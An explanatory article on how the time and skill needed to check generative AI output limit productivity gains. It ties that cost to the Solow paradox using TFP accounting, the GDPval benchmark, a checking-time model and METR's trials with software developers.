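# The cost of checking AI output, productivity, and the Solow paradox

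## What are verification costs and the Solow paradox, and why are they discussed together?

Verification cost is the time, skill and money people use to check whether an output is right before they rely on it. A newspaper bears this cost when an editor calls a source to confirm a quotation, and a bank does when a second clerk reviews a large payment. Generative AI has drawn new attention to it because the software produces a fluent draft in seconds, which someone then has to check.

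The Solow paradox is the gap between visible, heavy investment in computers and weak measured productivity growth. It is named after the American economist Robert Solow, who remarked on it in 1987. The phrase has come back into use with generative AI. Workers say the new tools save them hours, while national statistics show a smaller gain or, on some readings, hardly any so far. Economists have proposed the cost of checking AI output as one of several reasons for the difference.

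Generative AI is software that produces new text, computer code, images or sound in response to instructions. The systems that write text, called large language models, learn from enormous collections of writing which words tend to follow which, and they use those patterns to build a reply piece by piece. The reply is often correct, but false sentences read as smoothly as true ones, so a reader cannot tell them apart by style. Newer systems, known as agents, carry out whole tasks, such as changing a program or filing paperwork, with little supervision. An agent's mistake may already have affected a database or a bank account by the time someone finds it.

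### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Productivity is the output of a firm or country relative to the inputs it uses. Labour productivity is output per hour worked or, in some studies, per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to measured labour and capital combined. Capital means the equipment, buildings and software used in production over many years.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official American productivity figures, compares three imaginary trench-digging firms in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* Alice employs ten people with hand tools, while Bob employs two people and owns an excavator. Both firms dig a mile a day. Alice's firm produces a tenth of a mile per worker per day and Bob's produces half a mile, so Bob's labour productivity is five times Alice's.

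But Bob's excavator costs as much as eight more employees. With the excavator included, Bob uses the equivalent of ten workers to dig a mile, the same as Alice, so the two firms have the same TFP. Carlos, who owns the third firm, has two employees and the same kind of excavator but digs a mile and a half a day. He produces 50% more than Bob with the same inputs, so his TFP is 50% higher. TFP measures this difference but doesn't identify its cause, which might be better management or more skill with the machine.

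For a whole economy, economists work with growth rates, and they calculate TFP growth as whatever output growth remains after they have accounted for the growth of inputs:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

The shares are the fractions of the value of output that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Solow introduced this method in 1957, and BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology* describes the version the agency uses today. Suppose that in one year output grows by 3%, hours by 1% and capital by 4%, and that capital's share is 0.3. Labour productivity then grows by about 2%, and TFP grows by 3 − (0.3 × 4) − (0.7 × 1) = 1.1%. The other 0.9 points come from each worker having more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. A country that buys many computers can therefore raise its labour productivity without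 raising its TFP.

The official BLS count of hours covers all time spent at work, including coffee breaks and time when a machine is out of order. An hour an employee spends checking a draft therefore counts the same as an hour spent writing one.

### Verification cost in a single brief

Suppose an analyst needs ninety minutes to write a short brief by hand. That time includes some checking, since the analyst has to open a source to cite it and will usually notice while writing if two figures disagree. Now suppose the analyst gives the job to an AI tool, and writing the instruction and waiting for the draft take ten minutes.

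In one version of the story, the analyst checks the draft by opening each source to see that it exists and supports the claim, then following the argument to see whether the conclusion holds. In forty minutes of checking, the analyst finds and removes a reference to a nonexistent study. The brief has taken fifty minutes in all. The tool cut eighty minutes from the writing, but checking added forty, so the net saving is forty minutes. The verification cost, measured in time, is the forty minutes of checking.

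In the other version, the analyst sends the draft unread. The verification cost is zero and the saving is the full eighty minutes, but the invented study is still in the brief when it reaches the client. This is an escaped error, a mistake still present in the work when somebody hands it over. It may do no harm, or the client may base a decision on it. Any harm comes later, often to somebody else, and isn't counted in the analyst's ten minutes.

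The analyst's labour productivity is two-thirds of a brief per hour by hand, 1.2 briefs with the checked draft, and 6 with the unread draft. If the client pays the usual price, the unread brief will also look better in output statistics, which record the sale but not whether the brief is wrong. Any hours the client's staff spend sorting out the error enter the national total, but as the client's hours, with nothing linking them to the tool.

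Time is only part of the cost. Somebody who does not know the subject could spend forty minutes on the draft and still miss the invented study, so checking requires much of the knowledge that writing does. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the University of Oxford, argues in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that if people must verify what the tool produces, they still need the expertise it was supposed to replace.

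Frey gives an example from law. In spring 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms on Wall Street, filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court. The motion contained fabricated citations and other AI errors, which the firm's own review missed and opposing counsel caught. A single case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that errors can get through even at a firm with strong reasons to check and many people qualified to do it.

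### Solow's remark

The Solow paradox takes its name from a sentence in Solow's *We'd Better Watch Out*, published in the *New York Times Book Review* on 12 July 1987. The piece was a review of *Manufacturing Matters*, by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. Cohen and Zysman held that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing and that American industry had failed to take advantage of it. They added that they did not need to show any break in the pattern of productivity growth. Solow called this a cop-out and suggested that they, like everyone else, were embarrassed by the figures. He then wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

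Solow was puzzled that people felt they had lived through a technological revolution, but productivity growth had slowed down when they would have expected it to speed up. This happened everywhere, even in Japan, whose manufacturers were then overtaking American ones.

Solow offered no explanation in the review. Later writers have usually quoted only the last sentence, and many websites wrongly attribute it to the *New York Review of Books*. Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote a definitive citation* traces it to page 36 of the *Book Review* and points out that the *New York Review of Books* had no issue on that date. The remark also applied to a particular period, since US productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, roughly a decade after Solow wrote.

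### Why the two subjects meet

Many workers say generative AI saves them time. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming report results from a quarterly US survey. It asks people who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Everyone else counts as saving no time. By this measure, generative AI saved 1.4% of all US work hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

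That average includes the majority who had not used the tools. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of employed adults in the same survey had used generative AI for work in the past week. If they work about as many hours as other people, they saved an average of 5% to 6% of their time, or a little over two hours in a forty-hour week.

The savings are also uneven. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026 and found that a third of workers use AI at least monthly and say it saves them an hour a week or more. The 9% who report saving eight hours or more account for over half of all the hours saved. These totals are approximate because workers had to estimate how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and the quarterly survey collects their answers in broad brackets.

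AI's effect on aggregate US productivity growth appears small so far, according to Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff economists. US output per hour grew by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the average of 2.2% a year since 1947 given in BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Carollo, Crane and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

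In a survey of 6,000 executives in four countries, nearly 90% of firms said that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity over the previous three years (Rogelberg 2026, *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*). The same article quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, adapting Solow's line: "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data." Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also found no clear trace of AI in the aggregate figures at first, but decided in March 2026, after a large upward revision, that signs of it were appearing.

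The surveys and the statistics would probably differ somewhat in any case. Saving an hour raises measured labour productivity only if the worker uses it to produce more or records one hour less of work. If a worker finishes early and takes a longer lunch, the time counts as saved in the survey but doesn't change the national accounts.

The time spent checking AI output is another proposed reason. Frey calls it the "verification tax" and defines the net gain as the time saved in producing a draft minus the time spent making sure it can be trusted. For example, a worker may correctly report saving two hours on a draft while a colleague spends an hour checking it. The survey question would miss that hour because respondents report only on their own work, but the national count of hours would include it.

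Frey also believes that computers largely avoided this cost. A spreadsheet could spread a bad figure that somebody had typed in, but it did not make up its own arithmetic, and a search engine could return useless pages but did not invent sources. The argument in Social Europe is therefore that AI will do less for productivity than computers did. Other economists see the same history as a reason for patience, because the gains from computers did eventually show up in the statistics. So the dispute over checking is partly about whether Solow's paradox is the right comparison.

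The other proposed reasons are that gains are delayed while firms reorganise and train staff, that AI affects too few tasks to move a national total by much, and that the statistics miss part of what firms produce or invest. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) lists all three among the factors that govern the size and timing of AI's effect on productivity, and any of them could operate alongside the cost of checking.

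## How does checking limit the time a tool can save?

The analyst's checked brief took fifty minutes instead of ninety, so the tool made the work 1.8 times as fast. A faster tool could have saved at most ten more minutes, because checking took the other forty. Even if the instruction and the draft had taken no time, the analyst would have worked only 2.25 times as fast (90 ÷ 40).

### The ceiling on the speedup

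Suppose a task takes H minutes without the tool. With the tool, the worker spends P minutes specifying the task, L minutes waiting for the draft and V minutes checking it, plus some time on repairs if the check turns up a mistake. The total is therefore at least P + L + V, and

speedup ≤ H ÷ (P + L + V)

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) builds a wider model of checking from this bound, which does not depend on the tool's accuracy. A tool that never made a mistake would leave nothing to repair, but the same bound would apply if a worker still spent V minutes checking every draft.

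The bound is a form of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who discussed the limits of machines with many processors in 1967. If a fraction f of a job has to run in sequence and N processors share the rest, the job runs 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/N) times as fast as it would on one processor. Adding processors shrinks (1 − f)/N towards zero but doesn't change f, so the speedup never exceeds 1 ÷ f. If a quarter of the job has to run in sequence, the limit is four times. In AI-assisted work, specifying, waiting and checking correspond to the sequential part.

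Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the same idea to increasingly large tasks. Liang counts four kinds of human effort (specifying, checking, correcting, and breaking the job into pieces) and assumes that each grows in proportion to the size of the task. Under this assumption, a better tool lowers the effort per unit of work, but doubling the task still roughly doubles the effort. In Liang's simulations of tasks where 30% of the decisions are new to the tool, a more capable tool cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, and doubling the task doubled the effort with either tool.

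Liang concedes that this is essentially bookkeeping, because it assumes the proportionality. For checking, that assumption already fails in some kinds of work. When a computer can test the output, as it can with much code and with formal proofs, a person may spend hardly any time checking it, however long it is. The ceiling then rises to H ÷ (P + L). Somebody still has to decide what the tool should produce, so P does not fall to zero.

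### OpenAI's GDPval figures

OpenAI published the GDPval benchmark in 2025 to test AI models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks from their own jobs (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The tasks require files such as spreadsheets, slide decks and designs. Other professionals then compared unlabelled AI and human versions of the same task.

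The paper also gives times for 220 of the tasks. The professionals reported that a task took them 404 minutes on average, nearly seven hours. Graders needed 109 minutes to assess a task they had not graded before. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times as fast as the professional. Lijo calculates that if somebody reviews every draft, GPT-5 can make this work at most 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109) = 3.56 times as fast. An instant draft would raise the limit only to 3.7.

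The GDPval paper's estimates are much lower because they include the time spent on failed drafts. Graders judged GPT-5's work at least as good as the human's about 39% of the time. One estimate assumes that the professional asks for a single draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand in the other 61% of cases. That takes 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) = 360 minutes on average, a speedup of 1.12 times. The other assumes that the professional keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. Each attempt takes 113.5 minutes and succeeds 39% of the time, so the job takes 113.5 ÷ 0.39 = 291 minutes on average, a speedup of 1.39 times. Patwardhan and colleagues think the second speedup is slightly too low, since a professional would improve the instruction after each failure and get quicker at reviewing.

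They made the same calculations for three older OpenAI models. The last column below applies the ceiling formula to their figures.

| Model | Drafts as good as the human version, or better | Speed of drafting alone | Speedup, one try | Speedup, repeated tries | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 3.66× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 3.63× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 3.62× |
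| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 3.56× |

GPT-4o drafted fastest of the four models but would have slowed the professional down, with a speedup below 1. GPT-5 drafted slowest and saved the most time. Drafting speed is therefore almost no guide to the time saved, because even the slowest model took only a few minutes to draft, while review took 109 minutes.

Lijo quotes OpenAI's claim, in its announcement of GDPval, that frontier models can complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". The speed figure compares the professional's whole working time with the model's running time, and leaves out the time someone has to spend reading the result.

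The figure of 1.12 probably understates the speedup GPT-5 offered, because a draft that loses to an expert's version may still be usable. When OpenAI asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing drafts, they most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic. A professional who redid only 29% of the losing drafts would redo about 18% of all tasks, and the formula would give a speedup of about 2.2 times.

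Other simplifications push the opposite way. The calculations leave out P because the tasks came with complete instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length. They also leave out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that gets through. For review time, they use a grader's 109 minutes as a stand-in for a worker's. Graders were new to the task and had at least two versions to read and rank, so 109 minutes may be too long for somebody who knows the job. But ranking reports does not require checking every figure in them, and 109 minutes may be too short for a full check. The professionals' own times are self-reported, and the comparison does not count the time spent reviewing a human's work, which many firms would also do.

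These are 2025 models, and later ones do far better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. By April 2026 the figure was 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). That announcement gives no new drafting or review times. With GPT-5's times and an 84.9% success rate, the one-try calculation gives a speedup of 2.3 times, which is twice the figure for GPT-5 but still below the ceiling.

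Drafting has also become slower. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 worked more than 11 times as fast as the professionals, compared with 90 times for GPT-5, so a draft could take over half an hour. If the professional had to wait for it, the ceiling would fall to about 2.8, but L is close to zero for someone who does other work in the meantime. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs an adapted version of the benchmark, on which GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026. These are Elo points, which rank models against each other and don't measure review time.

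### How much checking is worth doing

The GDPval calculation uses the same 109-minute review time however often drafts fail, but a sensible person would probably check a reliable tool less. In an October 2026 preprint, Lijo, an independent researcher who also works on AI software, uses a mathematical model to work out how much less. Nobody has yet tested the model on people, but its mathematics comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy.

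Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q. The checker takes k minutes on average to find an error, and the chance of finding it in the next minute is the same however long the search has lasted. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then 1 − e^(−V/k). With k = 5, a checker finds about 63% of errors in five minutes and about 86% in ten. An error the checker finds takes R minutes to repair, and one the checker misses adds c minutes of work later.

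After V minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error and the checker has missed it is q × e^(−V/k). One more minute of checking has about a 1/k chance of finding such an error, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The extra minute is therefore worth, on average,

q × e^(−V/k) × (c − R) ÷ k minutes

and it pays for itself as long as this comes to more than one. At the very start, when V is zero, the first minute pays only if q is greater than k ÷ (c − R). This is the threshold error rate. Someone using a tool that errs less often than this should not check at all. If the tool errs more often, setting the expression equal to one and solving for V gives the best checking time:

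V = k × ln(q ÷ threshold)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an error that needs five minutes to find and ten to repair, but costs ten hours to sort out if it escapes (k = 5, R = 10, c = 600). The threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%, which is one draft in 118. The table shows the best checking time for tools of different quality. Its last column applies the result to a ninety-minute task with ten minutes of specifying and waiting, and includes the average time spent on repairs.

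| Drafts with an error (q) | Best checking time | Work that goes out with an error | Speedup on a ninety-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 2.9× |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 3.9× |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 0.85% | 5.4× |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 8.3× |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 9× |

The third column hardly changes, although the first tool makes sixty times as many mistakes as the last. This is because the checker stops when q × e^(−V/k), the share of drafts that go out with an undiscovered error, has fallen to the threshold. A worse tool takes longer to check, but the checker stops at the same share. As long as the tool's error rate is above the threshold, improving the tool saves time but doesn't reduce the errors left in the finished work. Those fall only once the tool is good enough to use unchecked. By then, the time spent specifying and waiting limits the speedup, here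 to 90 ÷ 10, or nine times.

Until the error rate reaches the threshold, each tenfold fall saves the same amount of checking time, k × ln 10, or about 11.5 minutes in this example. Suppose an escaped error wasted a hundred hours instead of ten. The threshold would drop to 0.08%, and the best checking time would be about 24 minutes at an error rate of 10%, 12 minutes at 1% and under a minute at 0.1%. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy would save as much time as going from 99% to 99.9%, although a chart of accuracy scores would show the second step as a tenth the size of the first. If an escaped error wasted only an hour, the threshold would be about 8%, and it would be reasonable not to check a tool that gets one draft in twelve wrong.

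Making errors easier to find has a different effect from making them rarer. If links to the sources, for example, cut the average search from five minutes to two and a half, the threshold would also halve, to 0.42%, and so would the share of work that goes out wrong. With a tool that errs 10% of the time, the best checking time would fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. With a tool that errs 1% of the time, it would rise from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because checking was barely worthwhile before and would now be more so. Expected total time, including time later lost to escaped errors, would fall in both cases.

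All of this assumes that the worker knows q. A new tool doesn't come with a reliable figure for a particular job, so a firm has to audit many drafts to find out before it can safely stop checking. Lijo calculates that a firm would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

### Over-trust

Over-trust means believing that a tool errs less often than it does, and so checking it too little. If a tool's true error rate is 10% but a worker believes it is 1%, then by the formula the worker should check for 12.3 minutes but checks for 0.8. The worker also finds and repairs fewer errors, so the task takes about 12 minutes less in total.

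However, the worker now lets through 8.5% of drafts with an error instead of 0.85%, or 7.6 more in every hundred. At 600 minutes each, those extra errors take about 46 minutes per draft on average. After subtracting the 12 minutes saved, the net loss to everyone concerned from the worker's over-trust is about 33 minutes per draft. Lijo shows that, in general, the loss is k × (m − 1 − ln m), where m is the factor by which the worker underestimates the error rate, provided that the worker still does some checking.

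Trusting a tool too little wastes less time than trusting it too much. Someone who believed that every draft from the same tool was wrong would check each one for nearly 24 minutes, but would lose only about 7 minutes per draft after accounting for the errors avoided. Guessing too high is therefore safer for a worker who is unsure of the error rate.

As with the unread brief, a time study will make the over-trusting worker look more productive. A firm that records minutes per task, but not what happens to the work afterwards, could end up rewarding the people who check least. It is harder to tell from the outside whether someone is over-trusting. In one experiment, management consultants worked faster with AI but were more often wrong on a task it handled badly. They may have trusted it too much, or they may have checked less because they saw little at stake.

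### The break-even error cost

The cost of an escaped error, c, is usually the hardest of these numbers to find. A wrong figure may do nothing in an internal memo and a great deal of harm in a court filing. Lijo proposes to leave it out of the measurement and to report the value at which the decision changes. This is the break-even error cost, the later cost of one escaped error at which the time a tool saves is exactly cancelled:

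break-even error cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task

Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks than people working without it. Over a hundred tasks it saves 1,800 minutes, so it saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes, or ten hours, to deal with. The managers of a legal department and a newsletter can therefore correctly reach opposite decisions from the same figures if errors take longer to deal with in legal work.

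Only the extra errors count, because people make mistakes without AI too. Measuring them requires an audit of finished work done with and without the tool, by someone who doesn't know which is which. A tool that is faster and no less accurate is clearly worth using, and one that is slower and no more accurate clearly isn't. A tool may also be slower but catch mistakes that people would have missed, in which case it saves time overall only if those mistakes would have taken up more time than the tool adds. If it adds six minutes per task and prevents two errors per hundred tasks, each escaped error would have to take up more than 300 minutes.

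The over-trusting worker above saved about 12 minutes per draft by cutting the check short, but let through 7.6 extra errors per hundred drafts. By the same calculation, this would have been reasonable if each escaped error wasted less than about 160 minutes, but in the example each one wastes 600.

The break-even figure is more practical than the checking model because it doesn't depend on any theory of how people search for errors. But it requires an audit, and audits miss errors. If an audit misses the same share of errors in both kinds of work, the difference between them will look smaller than it is, and the tool will seem to break even at a higher error cost than it really does.

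### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The exact numbers in the checking model depend on simple assumptions about errors and searches, and some of its results are less sensitive to those assumptions than others.

One assumption is that the chance of finding an error stays the same from minute to minute. A reader might instead catch obvious mistakes at once and then take very long over the rest, or might need time to understand a document before finding anything. Lijo tried both patterns and found that the logarithmic rule for checking time failed in each, and that the share of errors that escaped no longer stayed constant as the tool improved. Over-trust had the same effect as before. In twelve comparisons it never slowed the work or reduced the errors left in it, and in eleven it made the work faster and left more errors. Lijo also proves that, whatever the pattern of search,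 a lower estimate of the error rate never makes more checking worthwhile.

The model also assumes that the checker decides on V in advance. If the checker instead stops as soon as an error turns up, an error gets through in 0.84% of drafts when the tool errs 2% of the time, but in only 0.60% when it errs 30% of the time. In that version, a better tool makes the finished work very slightly worse.

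The derivation also assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters. If the harms from several errors add up, it still works with q as the average number of errors per draft, and the threshold stays the same. The derivation fails if a single error does all the damage, as when one invented citation discredits a whole court filing, because finding nine errors out of ten would then prevent almost none of the harm.

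The assumption of perfect repair matters more. If one repair in ten leaves the error in place, finding an error is worth a little less, and the threshold rises to 0.94%. Some of the errors the checker finds also remain in the finished work. About 1.9% of finished work contains an error at an error rate of 10%, compared with about 1.0% at a rate of 2%. Under this more realistic assumption, a better tool reduces errors in the finished work even while people still check it, because fewer drafts need repairs that can fail. The claim that better tools bring speed without quality is therefore too strong, though most of the improvement is still in speed.

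### When the worker does not bear the cost

In Lijo's model, the worker counts the whole cost of an escaped error, no matter who bears it. Many workers have no reason to count costs that fall on others. If a worker bears only a tenth of the cost, 60 minutes out of the 600, the worker's own threshold for checking is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. That worker won't check a tool that gets one draft in ten wrong, and will pass on all its errors. The result is even worse than that of over-trust in the same case, even though this worker knows exactly how often the tool errs.

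*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict of interest. The worker can do a task by hand, pass it to AI without checking the result, or pass it to AI and check the result. In the main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. Doing the task by hand takes up to 5 units of effort from the worker, less for more efficient workers, and the employer bears 30% of that.

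A worker who is poor at checking has only the first two choices. Handing the task over lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, which loses the worker 1.4 units, so the worker will do it if the effort saved is worth more than that. The employer loses 2.6 units and gets back at most 1.5 from the reduction in effort, so is always worse off. A worker who is good at checking may also hand the task over, but will catch enough of the AI's mistakes for the employer to gain.

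In this model, a worker's benefit from delegating is proportional to the share of the work delegated, so each worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing. Two workers with nearly the same skills will therefore work quite differently if one is just above the dividing line and the other just below. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises steeply with the amount delegated, the shift from delegating nothing to delegating everything becomes more gradual, but the general pattern remains.

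A better AI can leave the employer worse off. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker now loses only 0.7 units by handing over a task, so some workers who used to do the task by hand, with a 75% chance of success, will start to hand it over unchecked. On each of those tasks the employer loses 1.3 units and gets back at most about 0.4. The employer gains on tasks that workers were already delegating, so the total effect depends on how many workers switch. This can't happen in Lijo's model, where the worker always uses the tool and only decides how long to check. In both models, people who overestimate the AI do worse work. Huang and colleagues also find that people who underestimate it do more by hand, so they miss some of the gains and avoid some of the losses.

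Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with data on one radiologist, who read 38 chest X-ray cases both with and without AI. The radiologist matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases (44.7%) alone and 15 (39.5%) with AI, and took about a third less time with it. The AI alone matched them in 14 cases (36.8%). From these figures, they infer that the radiologist's checking caught about 9% of the AI's errors. This estimate rests on the one-case difference between the radiologist with AI and the AI alone. They present the example as a demonstration of how to fit the model to data, and it can't show whether the model is right.

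## What have trials found about speed, errors and checking?

To show how checking affects a tool's value, a trial has to measure how long the work takes with and without the tool, how many errors remain, and how long people spend checking. Almost every trial reports the time taken, but fewer count errors and very few time the checking. One trial that timed the checking found that AI slowed software developers down.

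### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers took part in the first half of 2025, all working on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and improve. Their projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and they had contributed to them for an average of five years.

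Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. Because the developers wrote their lists before the coin toss, AI could not change which tasks counted. When they could use AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

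In METR's trial of sixteen developers, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The interval is wide because the group was small. When Lijo re-analysed METR's public data with a method meant for small groups, the interval just included zero, so even the direction of the effect is barely clear.

The size of the slowdown also depends on the kind of average. AI increased the time for a typical task by 19% but total hours by 24%, because task times varied more with AI than without it. It is impossible to tell how often AI helped, because developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it. Lijo calculated that the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

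### Did reviewing cause the slowdown?

Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, at intervals of about ten seconds. After they dropped faulty recordings, 74 tasks remained, and developers could use AI in 44 of them. In those 44, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, about 4% waiting for it, and some time writing instructions for the AI. They sat idle somewhat more than when AI was not allowed, and spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up.

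Review time can't explain the whole slowdown. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, and 9% of the time with AI, about 11 minutes, goes to reviewing. Without the reviewing, the task would still take 108 minutes, 8 more than by hand.

The 9% probably understates the time developers spent finding out whether the AI's code was any good, because testing and debugging had a separate label that may include time spent running the AI's code to see if it worked. The developers also accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and each rejected suggestion had already taken time to request, wait for and read, and often to test. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw away all the changes and did the work by hand. All the developers said they had to modify the AI's code, and three-quarters said they read every line of it.

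Failed drafts seem to have taken up more time than reading good ones did. The same is true in the GDPval calculation, where most of the lost time comes from redoing rejected work. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer described an odd line of code that has to stay so that old data still works, which is hard to explain to a model.

The extra time did not lead to noticeably better code. Other programmers review changes before these projects accept them. The developers spent an average of 15 minutes fixing what the reviewer found in tasks with AI, compared with 9 minutes in tasks without it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

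Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: low reliability, unwritten knowledge, the size of the projects, the developers' familiarity with them, and over-optimism about AI. They call this analysis speculative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups with confidence. The developers lost the most time on the kinds of task they knew best, which fits the ceiling formula. Practice makes a task faster to do by hand, but specifying and checking an AI draft takes about as long as before, so the tool can save less time.

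### Felt speed and measured speed

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their task times by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut them by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% cut and 54 machine-learning specialists a 38% cut. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) puts the gap between the developers' forecast and the result at 43 percentage points. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to take 76 minutes with it but took 119, about 56% longer than forecast.

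They overestimated how much AI would help overall, but their forecasts were still useful for comparing tasks. On the third of tasks where they expected AI to save the most time, it did not slow them down.

The developers may have felt faster partly because the work felt easier. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended, which suggests they found some benefit in it. People may also remember a less tiring job as shorter.

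The trial shows that skilled people can misjudge whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, even just after doing the work. Surveys of time saved, such as the quarterly one by Bick, Blandin and Deming, ask people to make the same judgement, but one trial in an unusual setting can't show how far off those surveys are.

METR later surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked how much faster they did their tasks with AI and, separately, how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was three times for speed and, depending on the wording, between 1.4 and 2 times for value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who said the value of their work had increased ten times or more. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both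 had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

### The late-2025 follow-up

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools. By then many developers used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the original trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

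Both intervals include zero, and METR regards the figures as an unreliable guide to how much AI now helps, mainly because of which developers and tasks were included. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users tended not to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

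One participant admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it. Suppose this developer has one such task and nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%. AI would roughly halve the total time for all ten, from 38 hours to about 19, but the trial would measure a saving of only 5% if the developer left out the twenty-hour task.

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, re-analysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% for the whole sample and 12% for tasks on which developers had predicted a large time saving. Participants held back tasks of this sort, so the omissions probably lowered the estimate, as METR believes.

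Some of the other problems could bias the estimates in either direction. Developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some said the finished work differed in quality, or in how much testing and documentation it included. The estimates cover whole tasks, so they don't show how much time developers spent reviewing the agents' work. Even so, the change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup among returning developers is too large to ignore. METR thinks AI probably sped up developers by early 2026, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much.

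### Doing different tasks

Taking on different work is one of the main things people do with a new tool, and a trial that fixes the task in advance leaves this out. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. The measured speedup is large because building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the researcher would never have done that because it wasn't worth the time. This task substitution is METR's main explanation for why people report bigger gains in speed than in value.

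METR tried to measure how much time AI saves its own staff. It collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven employees in January 2026, and used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same successful work. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had spent, and METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The staff's own estimates of their speedup were lower than the model's.

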